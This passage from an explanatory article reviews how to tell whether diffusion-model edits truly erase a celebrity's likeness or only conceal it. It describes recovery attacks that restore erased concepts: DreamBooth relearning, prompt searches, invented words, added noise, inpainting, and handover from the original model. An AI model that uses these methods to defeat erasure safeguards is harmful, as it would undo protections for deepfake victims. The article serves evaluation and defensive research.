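Photographs of celebrities are easy to find, so erasing a name from a downloadable model may delay a determined user by only a few minutes. Liu and Zhang used DreamBooth training to bring back an erased cassette player in about four minutes on one graphics card. This is a good reason not to promise a deepfake victim too much, but it isn't evidence that the edited model retained her likeness, because the user supplied it.

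As with TEA, the edit is more useful when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. If the company also accepts only text input, users can only try to recover the face with written prompts.

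## Which tests can tell removal from concealment?

When a search fails to bring back Odile Marchbank's face, the edited model may have lost what it learned about her, or the search may have tried a route that the edit happened to block. More searches of the same kind won't settle which. It helps more to work out what removal and concealment each predict for several very different tests. Lu and colleagues, a different team from the inventors of MACE, took this approach in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

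### Two ways an edit could work

A common formula for guided image generation shows where their two mechanisms differ:

P(picture | name) ∝ P(picture) × P(name | picture)^α

The first factor is how likely the model is to draw a given picture at all, the second is how well the picture fits the name, and α sets how strong the guidance is. Guidance-based avoidance changes the second factor, while destruction-based removal shrinks the first factor for pictures of Marchbank.

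A well-chosen input, part of a picture of Marchbank, or extra randomness during generation should bring her back if an edit only makes the model avoid her, but not if it has removed her. As a developer strengthens a removal edit, the model should settle on a consistent substitute for her, such as a similar actress, while avoidance should produce more varied pictures, like those from an empty prompt.

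Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on ten objects and three art styles, with seven erasure methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − 1.75 × (copy's weights − old weights)

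RECE makes edits like UCE's, then repeatedly searches for vectors that still produce the concept and edits those too. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object. In the two columns for started pictures, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest.

| Method | Name | Invented word | UnlearnDiff | Started, 5 steps | Started, 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
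|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
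| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and both versions of ESD behaved like avoidance, since every kind of test brought back a good share of the objects. Gradient ascent came closest to removal, but it also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, so some of its resistance to the tests may just come from general damage to the model.

The other methods are harder to classify. RECE mostly withstood the prompt search but not the invented word. STEREO withstood both, yet the erased object returned in a fifth of the pictures for which the original model ran the first ten steps. The task-vector model did well on the tests in the table, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled the gap recognisably. Lu and colleagues also describe MACE as a mixed case, although their results tables don't include it.

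The test with added noise needs a fairer comparison. It makes 24 pictures per prompt and keeps the one that best matches the target. A model that draws a church in 1% of ordinary pictures, which is ESD-u's average rate, would have about a 21% chance of drawing at least one church in 24 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁴). Much of ESD-u's rise to 27.7% could therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the added noise.

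The covered-picture test, called inpainting, could be especially useful for celebrities. Lu and colleagues covered a central square, about a fifth of each picture. Their classifier recognised the object in 62 to 69% of cases whatever the method, but it judged the whole picture, most of which still came from the original. A better version for Marchbank would cover only her face, have the edited model fill it in, and run a face recogniser on the result. Her hair, neck and shoulders would make a face the natural way to complete the picture, so an edit that merely suppresses faces would be less likely to pass by drawing an empty garden.

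The consistency of the replacement is weaker evidence, because an edit that redirects Marchbank's name to one actress would produce a consistent substitute while leaving everything the model learned about Marchbank in place. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes look like this.

### Letting the original model start the picture

The test with started pictures comes from an earlier study, *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024). Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues had the original model begin a picture and the edited model finish it, using the same prompt. After the original model had done a quarter of the steps, a model edited with ESD-x could finish a picture in Van Gogh's style, and one edited with Ablating Concepts could finish a dragon in the style of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. They concluded that such methods conceal concepts by detaching them from their prompts.

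They proposed two scores for these finished pictures. For the Concept Confidence Score (CCS), they train a classifier to tell the original model's pictures from the edited model's, then average its confidence that the finished pictures belong with the original's. The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) measures how close a finished picture is to what the edited model draws by itself:

CRS = average of (2/π) × arctan(cos(f(p), f(u)))

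where f(p) is the embedding of the finished picture and f(u) that of the edited model's own picture. A high CCS and a low CRS suggest concealment. The Star Wars robot R2-D2 is probably the nearest thing to a celebrity in their main tables. After erasure with Ablating Concepts, its CCS was 0.98 or 0.99 with all three classifiers they tried. The result for *Starry Night* under ESD-x was much less clear, at 0.18 to 0.40.

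For erased concepts, the published CCS formula averages the probability that a picture does not belong with the original model's, which would make a high score good. In the tables and discussion, however, a high score is bad, so the reported figures make sense only if they measure the confidence described above.

CCS also has a weakness specific to testing celebrity erasure. Suppose an edited model draws empty gardens for Marchbank's name, while the original draws portraits. The classifier could learn only to distinguish pictures with a face from pictures without one. If the original model starts a portrait and the edited model finishes it with a stranger's face, the classifier may group the result with the original's pictures. The score would then suggest that Marchbank had returned, even though the face is someone else's. A face recogniser would be a better way to check whether the finished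 picture shows Marchbank.

When the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it, the result also depends on how much of the picture the original supplies. Sharma and colleagues trained two copies of Stable Diffusion further on flower pictures, leaving the desert rose out of one copy's training set. That copy still produced a desert rose when the original had done about the first 55% of the steps, because the unfinished picture already contained enough of the flower. Recovery after that point is therefore no evidence that a model has retained a concept, though recovery after only 10 or 20% of the steps, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, is much better evidence.

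The 55% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from one flower, and Stable Diffusion had probably seen desert roses before this extra training. The figure could also differ for faces. The MACE paper argues that a particular identity appears late in denoising, so an early handover may supply a head and shoulders but little of Marchbank's likeness. Researchers could measure the limit with portraits of people the model never saw.

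### What later work made of these scores

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied CCS and CRS to newer methods, including some designed to resist hostile prompts. They erased ten objects at once from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model than those in most celebrity tests. Six methods had CCS values between 0.62 and 0.85 and CRS values between 0.14 and 0.26, which suggests that the objects remained in the model.

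But these six methods had barely concealed the objects. With ordinary prompts, a classifier still found the objects in 64 to 78% of pictures, compared with 87% before the edits. That failure is clear without testing the model's inner workings. The golf-ball example on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is more relevant because the resistant methods blocked hostile prompts but still failed the deeper test.

UCE and RECE had the opposite problem in the ten-object experiment. The classifier found none of the erased objects, but only because both edits had badly damaged the model. The score for how well its pictures matched ordinary captions fell from 31.6 to about 22.

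Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, had a CCS of 0.18 and a CRS of 0.82. It also did well on other tests, where the objects appeared in 8% of pictures from ordinary prompts and 14.5 to 17.2% under three prompt attacks. But the CRS formula printed in 2024 can't give more than 0.5, because the cosine can't exceed 1 and the arctangent of 1 is π/4. Deng and colleagues must have calculated the score differently, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. AVCE also trains against checks on the model's internal responses, so a good result on a similar check is weaker evidence than a good result on an unrelated test.

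One of those training checks could make a useful test in its own right. It temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights and keeps the edits everywhere else. It then measures how much the name still changes the prediction:

‖ε̂(z, name) − ε̂(z, ∅)‖²

If restoring the original cross-attention weights made only a small difference, that would suggest that the edits outside cross-attention also block the concept. A method that edits only cross-attention would always fail this test, because restoring those weights restores the original model. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the key and value matrices that such methods usually edit make up 2.2% of the image network's weights.

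### The model that never saw her

The most informative comparison would be with a model trained in the same way but without Marchbank's photographs. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, argues that claims of unlearning should always name such a reference model, or the best available substitute. If the edited model can do something that the reference can't, the deleted data still influences the edited model. There is no reason for the edit to suppress anything the reference can also do.

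The second half of that rule matters for descriptions. A model never trained on pictures of Marchbank would still have learned what red hair, freckles and narrow faces look like from pictures of other people. Asked for a freckled, red-haired detective with a narrow face, it might occasionally draw somebody whom a recogniser labels as Marchbank. Suppose this happens in 3% of the reference model's pictures and 4% of the edited model's. With a few hundred pictures from each, the difference could easily be chance, and the 4% would be no evidence that the edited model retains her likeness. An edit that lowered the rate to 0% might have gone too far, making it harder to draw freckled, red-haired women in general.

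Developers rarely have this reference model, because training it takes as much computation as the retraining they wanted to avoid. It also differs from the original by chance, since two training runs on the same photographs produce somewhat different models. Cosma and Finke (2026) reduced these chance differences in *RULER*, a set of measures for checking unlearning, by training both models from the same random starting point. They used small classifiers, which take little computation to retrain, and they say the comparison suits occasional audits better than individual requests.

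A substitute that needs less compute is to train two copies of an existing model further, one with the target and one without. Sharma and colleagues did this with a flower and Xiao and colleagues with a person, but the existing model may already have been trained on the target. The unseen-person control requires no retraining, but it shows only how the model handles people who weren't in its training data, not what this model would do if it had never been trained on Marchbank.

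Even a perfect reference model can be the wrong target if the aim is protection. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop a face recogniser from matching photographs of chosen people. They had left those people out of the training data, but the recogniser could still match them because it had learned to compare faces in general. To prevent this, the researchers had to alter the recogniser deliberately. The same probably applies to generators such as Arc2Face, which copy a face from a photograph.

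### Judges that use more than the face

A vision-language model can compare whole pictures, including back views and smeared faces. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used one to evaluate Diversified Unlearning, which trains an erasure on the name in many contexts, such as "Henry Cavill waving", and keeps the same context in the anchor prompt.

The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares a generated picture with a reference picture of the celebrity. It grades the resemblance from 0 to 4 on body shape, colours, texture and facial features, with instructions to treat the face as "the most decisive factor". A picture with a partly distorted face can still score 3 if the hair and general appearance match. A back view of Marchbank in her detective's coat might score 1 or 2.

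Pham and colleagues convert the average grade to a percentage, which makes the results ambiguous. A grade of 1 means that the person is almost certainly somebody else but may share the target's gender or age group. A score of 25% could therefore come from a model that always draws a stranger of Marchbank's age, or from one that draws Marchbank perfectly in a quarter of its pictures and nothing like her in the rest. The share of pictures graded 3 or 4 would distinguish these models.

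This affects their version of the added-noise test on ten erased celebrities. ESD scored 11.8% with ordinary prompts and about 28% with added noise, but we can't tell from the average whether the noise produced a larger number of clear likenesses or of vaguely similar strangers. UCE scored only 2.0% with added noise, although invented words had brought back recognisable actors in most pictures from UCE models. A model can apparently pass the noise test and still contain the likeness. UCE's low score may also be partly due to general damage to the model, since its pictures of 15 celebrities it was supposed to keep scored only 31.4%, compared with 76.7% for another method, ACE.

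A vision-language judge can also give too much weight to clothes. The grading instructions include clothing colour, so a stranger in a similar coat scores higher and the real Marchbank in a new coat scores lower. Several reference pictures with different outfits would reduce this problem.

Human raters can better judge whether a picture would remind people of Marchbank, which is what matters for deception. But their answers depend on who they are and what the researcher tells them. Someone who has never watched *Harbour Nine* may miss an obvious likeness, and a fan who expects Marchbank may see her in any red-haired woman on a quay. The test with fans described earlier should therefore hide which model and prompt produced each picture, and let raters answer "nobody I recognise".

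### Looking inside the model

A person or program that judges pictures can find only what the model draws. Representation-level checks examine the vectors that the model computes internally. Cosma and Finke's main measure takes the vector that a classifier computes for each record just before its final answer, and compares it with the vector from a model retrained without the deleted records:

M₂ = average similarity for deleted records − median similarity for kept records

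An M₂ of 0 means that the edited model agrees with the retrained model equally well on deleted and kept records. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a trace of the deleted data. Across ten tabular datasets, four unlearning methods passed the usual output checks, but M₂ was significantly negative in 10 of 12 conditions.

The differences were tiny (0.005 or less) and depended on the choice of formula. A simpler significance test had detected traces in all 12 conditions, but when Cosma and Finke replaced the median with a mean, it detected them in only 3, and the sign reversed in 5. They also found no risk that an attacker could exploit with access only to the classifier's answers. A trace inside a model may therefore be real even if no one can use it to recover the data.

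A second measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. It finds the kept record most similar to each deleted one, then ranks that similarity against the same figure for the kept records. A deleted record that blends in should rank near the middle, at 0.5. Cosma and Finke tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people. Before unlearning, M₄ was 0.94 when they selected 1% of the photographs for deletion. Afterwards it stayed between 0.70 and 0.91 with two methods, but a third lowered it to 0.24, which they interpret as moving the faces too far away.

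Cosma and Finke take the high values as evidence that the classifier had memorised identities, even though its task was to predict gender. The values could also be high because one per cent of the photographs is about 43, probably of very few people, and a person with a typical face might lie close to others in any model. In the same experiment, M₂ stayed near 0 but varied a lot, so the comparison with a retrained model didn't clearly confirm the trace. They didn't test image generators, where a tester would also have to choose a layer, a denoising step and a prompt.

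### Four models with the same recognition rate

The table gives expected results, not measurements, for four hypothetical edited models that never produce a recognisable Marchbank from her name. The first suppresses faces for her name but retains what it learned about her. The second also retains that knowledge but redirects her name to a stranger. The third has lost that knowledge and treats her name as an unfamiliar woman's. The fourth draws everyone badly.

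| Test | Face suppressed | Name redirected | Knowledge removed | Broadly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate from her name | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Face ratio from her name | Low | High | High | Usually low |
| Recognition of other celebrities | High | High | High, except perhaps lookalikes | Low |
| Whole-image judge on back views | May find her | Low | Low | Low |
| Prompt search or invented word | Often finds her | Often finds her, unless the edit blocks the text route | Finds her no more often than a stranger | Rarely finds anyone |
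| Filling in her covered face, with an empty prompt | Often her | Often her | A stranger | A badly drawn face |
| Further training on other people | She may return | She may return | She stays absent | Everyone may improve, including her |
| Relearning from her photographs | Faster than a stranger | Faster than a stranger | As slow as a stranger | Slow for everyone |

The face ratio distinguishes suppression from redirection, and checking whether other celebrities are still recognizable identifies the damaged model. Redirection and removal are the hardest to tell apart because both models draw a convincing stranger when given her name. Only the last four tests can separate them, and a redirected model could still pass some of those.

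Telling the four models apart takes the face ratio, a recovery test and pictures of other people. Recovery should succeed after suppression or redirection and fail after removal or damage. The face ratio should then separate the models within each pair, since suppression and damage give few faces while redirection and removal give many. But a damaged model may still draw faces that a detector accepts and a recogniser can't identify, which would make it look like removal. Pictures of other people are needed to tell those two apart.

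Those other people should include both close lookalikes and people who are nothing like Marchbank, because thorough removal may itself harm her neighbours. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* compares thirteen methods on objects. STEREO almost eliminated the erased objects, which indirect prompts recovered only 3.5% of the time, but its preservation score for closely related objects was 18.0. A gentler method, SEOT, scored 85.1 on preservation, while indirect prompts recovered the target 24.5% of the time. The paper derives a lower limit on this side effect:

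γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ measures how far the edit shifts the model's internal responses to other concepts, κ is the share of the target's responses that overlap with theirs, ε is the highest remaining chance of drawing the target, and L describes how strongly the pictures depend on the model's internal responses. The limit applies to internal shifts, which needn't visibly spoil a picture. But STEREO's preservation score fell as overlap increased, from 32.0 when the target was a castle to 1.8 when it was a dog. If only Marchbank's lookalikes are drawn less well, the damage may be a side effect of removing her, but if everyone is, the edit has harmed the model more generally.

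Combining the results into one number hides these differences. *MACE* did this with two measures, and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) does it with four, again using a harmonic mean. Two invented models show the problem, with higher scores better in every column:

| Model | Target absent from ordinary prompts | Other concepts kept | Nearby concepts kept | Hostile prompts resisted | Harmonic mean |
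|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name redirected | 98 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 91.7 |
| Knowledge removed | 99 | 95 | 80 | 95 | 91.6 |

The redirected model does better on nearby concepts and worse on hostile prompts, so the two models' combined scores are almost equal, even though only one has lost what it learned about Marchbank.
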